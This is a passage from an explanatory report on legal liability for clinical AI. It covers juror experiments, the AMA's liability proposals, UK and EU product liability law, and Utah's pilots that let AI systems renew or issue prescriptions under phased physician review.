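| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, agreeing with the AI raised a physician's score more than giving the standard dose did. Physicians who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than those who went against it, whichever dose they gave. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added only 0.68 points. Legal scholars had expected the standard dose to be the safe choice whatever the AI recommended.

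For US adults in 2023, the same calculation gives 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this as a successful replication, and the four averages do fall in the same order. But the credit for following the AI was about a third of what it had been. The two studies recruited people differently and asked slightly different questions, so the drop may not mean that the public has lost faith in AI. Still, it would be rash to advise a doctor today using the 2020 figures.

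All four samples gave their lowest score to the physician who rejected standard advice. A doctor generally looks worse for rejecting advice than for following it. Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans whenever the AI flags something. In treatment decisions, the defensive choice may be to agree with the AI.

Following the AI's advice would not always protect the doctor. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the risk of being held liable also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose a physician is confident that the AI's dose is wrong and thinks it would injure 5% of patients like this one, compared with 2% for her own dose. If injured patients win half their cases when she follows the AI and three-quarters when she rejects it, her risk of liability is 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5) for following and 1.5% (0.02 × 0.75) for rejecting.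 She is legally safer overriding the advice if her confidence is justified.

The invented cases leave out most of a trial. Participants read a short text and answered alone online, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. The missing testimony may matter most in the cancer case, where one dose was five times the other and a lay participant couldn't know how dangerous that might be. In a real trial, an oncologist would explain it. The German physicians knew more about medicine, but they came from four academic hospitals, and probably few had the forensic experience of a court's usual expert.

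The percentage of participants who side with the patient also can't be read as a percentage of verdicts. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the double-reading study, a majority of jurors would start out on the patient's side in about 94% of juries after a single reading and 47% after a double reading. Discussion could then widen or close that gap. These experiments are good evidence that the AI's opinion affects how people judge the same mistake, but they can't be used to predict how often doctors will lose or how much a patient will accept to settle.

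### Responsibility gap, moral crumple zone and liability sink

Scholars have three terms for what can go wrong when people and machines share a decision, and writers often use them as if they meant the same thing.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the **responsibility gap** in 2004. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control. When such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is fully responsible, as Habli and colleagues concluded about the AI Clinician.

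Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the idea of the **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes in the minutes that followed.

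The **liability sink** of Lawton and colleagues concerns the legal claim, which lands on the clinician.

The gap is a shortage of responsibility, while the crumple zone puts too much blame on one person. They can occur together, since people who can't find a culprit in a complicated system may blame whoever was most closely involved. But either can occur alone. If a developer knew that its software miscalculated doses and hid the fact, the developer is plainly responsible and there is no gap, but newspapers could still blame the physician who approved the dose.

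The person blamed for a harm may also not be the one who pays for it. A doctor whose hospital pays the damages may lose no money but still face an investigation by her regulator and colleagues who no longer trust her. Johns Hopkins research that Bettelheim cites found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought this was because people see the human operator as controlling the technology.

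The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A compensation fund that paid every injured patient without asking who was at fault would stop the doctor from being a liability sink, but newspapers could still blame the doctor. Better investigations might stop that by tracing an accident to a design decision or a staffing cut. Neither remedy would close the responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the error. However, a company can agree to answer for its product's unforeseeable errors, or the law can require it to, as strict liability comes close to doing.

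### The AMA's proposals

The American Medical Association's governance framework of 13 October 2026 concerns AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it bases each party's accountability on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a separate brief on liability at the end of the month gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities, on the grounds that much of the development and deployment of AI is outside a physician's control. An opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review suggests one possible division. Developers would answer for the design, the training data and their claims about performance; health systems for testing the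 software locally and training staff; and clinicians for using it appropriately and documenting why they relied on it or overrode it.

Dividing responsibility doesn't guarantee that the patient is compensated. Suppose a court awards the sepsis patient's family $1 million and assigns 50% to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the physician. If the developer is insolvent and each party owes only its own share, the family loses $500,000. If the law lets them collect the full amount from any of the three, the hospital may have to pay the developer's share. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, which would reduce this problem.

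Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses. If the hospital had signed one, it might have to reimburse the developer for its $500,000. A hospital that needs the software may have little power to refuse the clause. Without limits on these clauses, a vendor could use its contracts to undo the rest of the reform.

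The AMA went further on 9 November. Its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, voted to seek laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy puts liability for defective products on vendors, manufacturers and distributors. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants to protect physicians who used a product as intended, and to make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm from products they mandate.

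Together, these protections could leave some patients with nobody to sue. If a physician rejects a correct warning about a brain bleed, the vendor owes nothing because its software worked. If the physician is also immune, the patient gets no compensation. A narrower protection would avoid this. The law could provide that disagreeing with software is not in itself evidence of negligence, but still let the patient prove that the physician read the scan carelessly. That would address the penalty in Bernstein's experiments.

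### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Medical Protection criticises a gap in the UK's Consumer Protection Act and wants the law reformed. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, sees more merit in the existing law. In its draft statement on AI harms, issued for consultation in early 2026, it stresses that negligence is flexible. A court can examine everyone in the supply chain and ask what each should have done.

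Phillips finds this attractive because a court could blame both a hospital that deployed AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. She concedes that it offers little certainty until courts have decided some cases. The patient must also prove fault inside an opaque system, possibly against a company in another country. Since English courts consider professional guidance when they set the standard of care, medical bodies could reduce the uncertainty now by specifying what a doctor should check before accepting a recommendation.

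The European Union has chosen strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

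- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.
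- A developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to somebody else's mistake, and it cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

Under the last of these rules, if a defect in the sepsis software produced the dose and the physician carelessly approved it, the patient could claim full damages from the developer. The developer would then have to seek a contribution from the physician or hospital. A licence that leaves the final decision to doctors, like the one in Alabama, should not protect the developer from the patient's claim. The rule gives injured patients a realistic alternative to suing the doctor.

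The EU's product liability directive still lets patients sue doctors for negligence under national law. It doesn't help a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI system's sound advice, because the product was not defective. Systems placed on the market before the new rules apply stay under the old ones. The European Commission had proposed a companion law on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

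A US proposal would make the AI company a health care provider. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would let states license companies to deliver care through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a provider-patient relationship exists when a patient relies on such a service. That relationship normally creates a duty of care, so the patient could presumably sue the company as she would sue a doctor. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill this year, but neither passed one.

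### Objections to shifting liability

Developers and their supporters fear that heavier liability will keep useful products off the market. Michael Bruno, a radiologist who worked on the double-reading study, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the risk of liability could discourage investment in technology that could reduce medical errors. If a system would save 100 patients and injure 10, and its maker has to pay for the 10 but earns nothing extra for the 100, the maker may decide not to sell it. Drug manufacturers face the same problem but still sell drugs, charging enough to cover the claims. This spreads the cost of injuries across everyone who benefits instead of leaving it with the few who were hurt.

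A developer can also object that it doesn't control what happens in the hospital. Staff may use the software on patients it was not designed for, enter bad data or ignore its warnings. This is a good argument against making developers pay for every bad result. It is weaker when the developer knew how busy wards use its product but designed it as if doctors had plenty of time.

A physician who cannot be liable for following a tool as intended has less reason to check it, and experiments with planted errors suggest that doctors already miss many mistakes. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their liability, just as hospitals have their own reasons for wanting vendors to monitor the software. But fear of a lawsuit is a crude way to make doctors careful, especially if it mostly leads them to agree with the tool.

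AdvaMed, the trade group for US device makers, has asked the FDA to avoid postmarket monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Limiting this monitoring would also affect liability. A patient who wants to prove that the sepsis software was defective needs to know how often it recommended dangerous doses elsewhere, and a doctor who rejected its advice needs the same figures to defend herself. If nobody has to collect them, both will have to argue from a single case.

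## What happens when the system may act without a clinician's approval?

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device in the United States to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

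The developer tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared its results with those of specialist graders. It detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the software would correctly refer 174, miss 26 and refer 80 others unnecessarily. A specialist would soon correct the false alarms, but the patients it missed might wait a year for another test.

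IDx-DR can only refer a patient or postpone the next test. Utah has agreed to let an AI system authorise a pharmacy to supply a drug, and the state is gathering most of the safety evidence while patients use the system.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to relax state rules temporarily for individual companies. The first clinical use it authorised was prescription renewal by Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce the rules that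 would otherwise forbid this.

Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

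The software must pass a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The agreement originally listed 192 drugs and combinations, including anticoagulants such as apixaban and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Doctronic may not renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people can misuse them. The list includes ibuprofen,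 naproxen and several other pain drugs, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that pain drugs were excluded.

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician who works for Doctronic. The Division agreed not to discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. The FAQ nevertheless describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". The agreement leaves the patient's right to sue intact, so a physician protected from state discipline could still face a negligence claim over a renewal they never saw.

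### Three phases of review

Some early reports described the AI as renewing prescriptions without a physician. Under the agreement, that was the eventual aim, and review by Doctronic's physicians would decline in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
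| Three | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Accounts differ on whether the 250 applied to all drugs together or to each class. The signed agreement set it at 250 patients overall, an average of 1.3 per listed drug. Patients taking statins could therefore have made up most of the count before a physician reviewed any apixaban renewals. The state later changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can enter phase two. If the new groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, phase one would cover 2,250 prescriptions.

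In phase two, physicians still review every renewal, but the patient may already have the tablets by then. In the sense that matters for who decides, the system therefore becomes autonomous in phase two rather than phase three.

If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Phase three would be poor at catching rare errors. Suppose the system makes 2,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. The state would then depend on patients, pharmacists and the software's own alarms to reveal the problem.

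### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| The AI's decision | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer disagreed |
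|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

In the 65 cases, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. In phase two, the pharmacy could have dispensed the drugs in those cases before the physician asked for that information. The 87 unnecessary escalations took up patients' time, but the state said overcaution was welcome in a new system.

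Physicians also disagree with each other. According to state results quoted by Human Progress, at least one of two physicians agreed with a recommended renewal in 97% of cases. If 91% is the average agreement rate for the two physicians, both agreed with the renewal in 85% of cases, one agreed in 12% and neither did in 3%, so they would have agreed with each other in 88% of cases. This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for its medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another.

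The comparison is reassuring about ordinary cases, but it is weak evidence of safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer might not know about it either, and the two would agree. The reviewers were also checking decisions the AI had already made, as were the doctors who accepted many mistakes in the planted-error experiments.

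Agreement with physicians also doesn't show that patients did well. A physician had to authorise every request in phase one, so the data cannot show what happens when nobody checks first. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

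Doctronic's pre-launch evidence was even less relevant, because it came from urgent care rather than from decisions about whether someone should stay on a drug for years. In its study of 500 visits, co-written by two of the company's founders, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and judge whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

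The state refused the next day. The two officials who had signed the agreement replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

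The reply fairly answers the claim that patients were in danger in April. It does not address the board's main objection, which is to the renewals without a physician's assessment that begin in phase two. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction in a letter to the board's chair. It noted that physicians were still reviewing renewals but opposed letting an AI approve them without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

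The dispute also shows how little formal power the doctors had. The board oversees the profession, but an AI office and a licensing division could authorise software to do part of a doctor's job without consulting the board. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised other problems in March in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026). She credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but criticises the limited evidence from before the launch and the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results. She also notes that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability, and that patients could lose a useful contact with their doctor, since doctors use an expiring prescription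 to get a patient in for a check-up.

The state has acted on much of this. It published the five-month results, began an independent evaluation and now lists Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing Doctronic's statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Doctronic's terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient with one prescription would pay at most $24 in six months, so the cap would have been $200 even for a fatal bleed. The office's FAQ now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or self-insure.

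The lost check-up is harder to replace. Doctronic does not tell the patient's usual doctor about a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the doctor may find it in the Surescripts record.

### Missing records and the case for access

Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether her kidneys are failing or her blood pressure has fallen too low. The office's memo lists other things Surescripts can miss, including a new diagnosis, a pregnancy, and a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

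The memo considers requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full health record or, failing that, arrange a free video visit. It instead recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record why they decline, partly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memo contradicts this reasoning by proposing that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory results on file, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

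Its better argument is that ordinary care often falls short of the board's description too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve batches of renewals without looking closely at each one. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Without the AI, someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets may have to stop taking them.

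The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. It is unknown how many of those deaths faster renewals could prevent, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. The memo also concedes that the comparison with other hurried settings is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. A useful trial would compare gaps in treatment, hospital admissions and harmful renewals between Doctronic's patients and similar patients who use the ordinary system.

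### From renewals to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more clinical pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care without human review. Legion Health already had an agreement to renew prescriptions, and the state now has five pilots of this kind. The details below come from the state and from Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

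| Company | What the AI may do | Review in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | A physician approves each renewal |
| Legion Health | Renew existing prescriptions | A physician reviews 250 requests and must agree with over 98% |
| August AI | Renew long-term drugs for stable adults | A licensed prescriber reviews each renewal |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams or gels | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
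| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and plan exercises for pelvic floor problems | A physical therapist reviews each plan |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's pilot goes further than the renewal agreements because the AI issues the first prescription. No earlier doctor has made the diagnosis or chosen the drug, but the limits are much tighter. The AI must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne, and it cannot prescribe tablets. Before it can prescribe without waiting for a physician, physicians must have agreed with it at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and it must not have missed any of these exclusions. A wrong acne cream is also much easier to correct than a wrong anticoagulant.

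Doctronic's original agreement uses how often the system matches physicians' decisions as a benchmark but sets no minimum, while the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to match them over 98% of the time, rising to over 99% in the next 1,000 requests. Doctronic's 91% would miss both thresholds. But if two physicians disagree on 12% of renewals, as Doctronic's figures suggest, any system must disagree with at least one of them in each of those cases, so its average agreement cannot exceed 94%. A system could then pass a 98% threshold only if it handled simpler drugs, its reviewers agreed with each other more often, or its reviewers tended to approve whatever they saw. Counting serious errors separately would be a better test.

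*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that new proposals to the programme will now need clinical and technical vetting by third parties that the office approves. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals and list possible long-term models of regulation. One model would license an AI somewhat like a physician, with a supervised "digital residency".

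Doctronic's status is less settled. Its first 12 months ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and did not report that any medication group had entered phase two.

### What prescribers would accept

In a survey released in June 2026, 136 US prescribing clinicians gave their views on three features that the researchers consider essential for autonomous prescribing.

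**Escalation by confidence.** The clinicians would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system handed over cases when its confidence was too low. This requires an accurate confidence figure for each decision. Of the renewals a system rates as 95% likely to be right, about 95 in 100 should be right. Doctronic's agreement requires escalation above set levels of complexity, but it doesn't require a tested confidence figure for each renewal.

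What clinicians wanted from the system when it was uncertain depended on the reason for the uncertainty. If the system lacked the knowledge to judge the case, they wanted it to abstain. If the medicine itself was ambiguous, for example because there were two reasonable treatments, they preferred a summary of the competing options. They would not be able to tell from a single low-confidence warning which situation they were in.

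Clinicians were willing to accept liability only if they could see how the system had reached its conclusion, knew how uncertain that conclusion was, and made the decision themselves. The physician named on a Doctronic renewal in phase two or three would have no chance to do any of this before the drug was dispensed.

The researchers had argued for these features before testing them, and a survey measures what clinicians say they would accept, not whether the features keep patients safe. The features would also remove much of the system's autonomy. It would abstain when it lacks knowledge, offer options when the case is ambiguous and let a physician decide before accepting liability, so it would act alone only in cases it could judge with high confidence. Those cases might still include a large share of routine renewals.

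### A federal bill

Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. However, it declined to comment on Doctronic and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the state would handle what falls under its own authority and leave the FDA to decide its position.

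The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would allow an AI system to count as a "practitioner" that can prescribe drugs under federal law. The system would need both authorisation from the state concerned and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA. A state could then let software prescribe without a physician's name on the order.

Under the bill, the evidence a device needs would still depend on its route through the FDA's existing review system. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* lists these routes, which range from full premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence, to clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The bill's sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, and in July 2026 it was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before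 the current term ends in January 2027.
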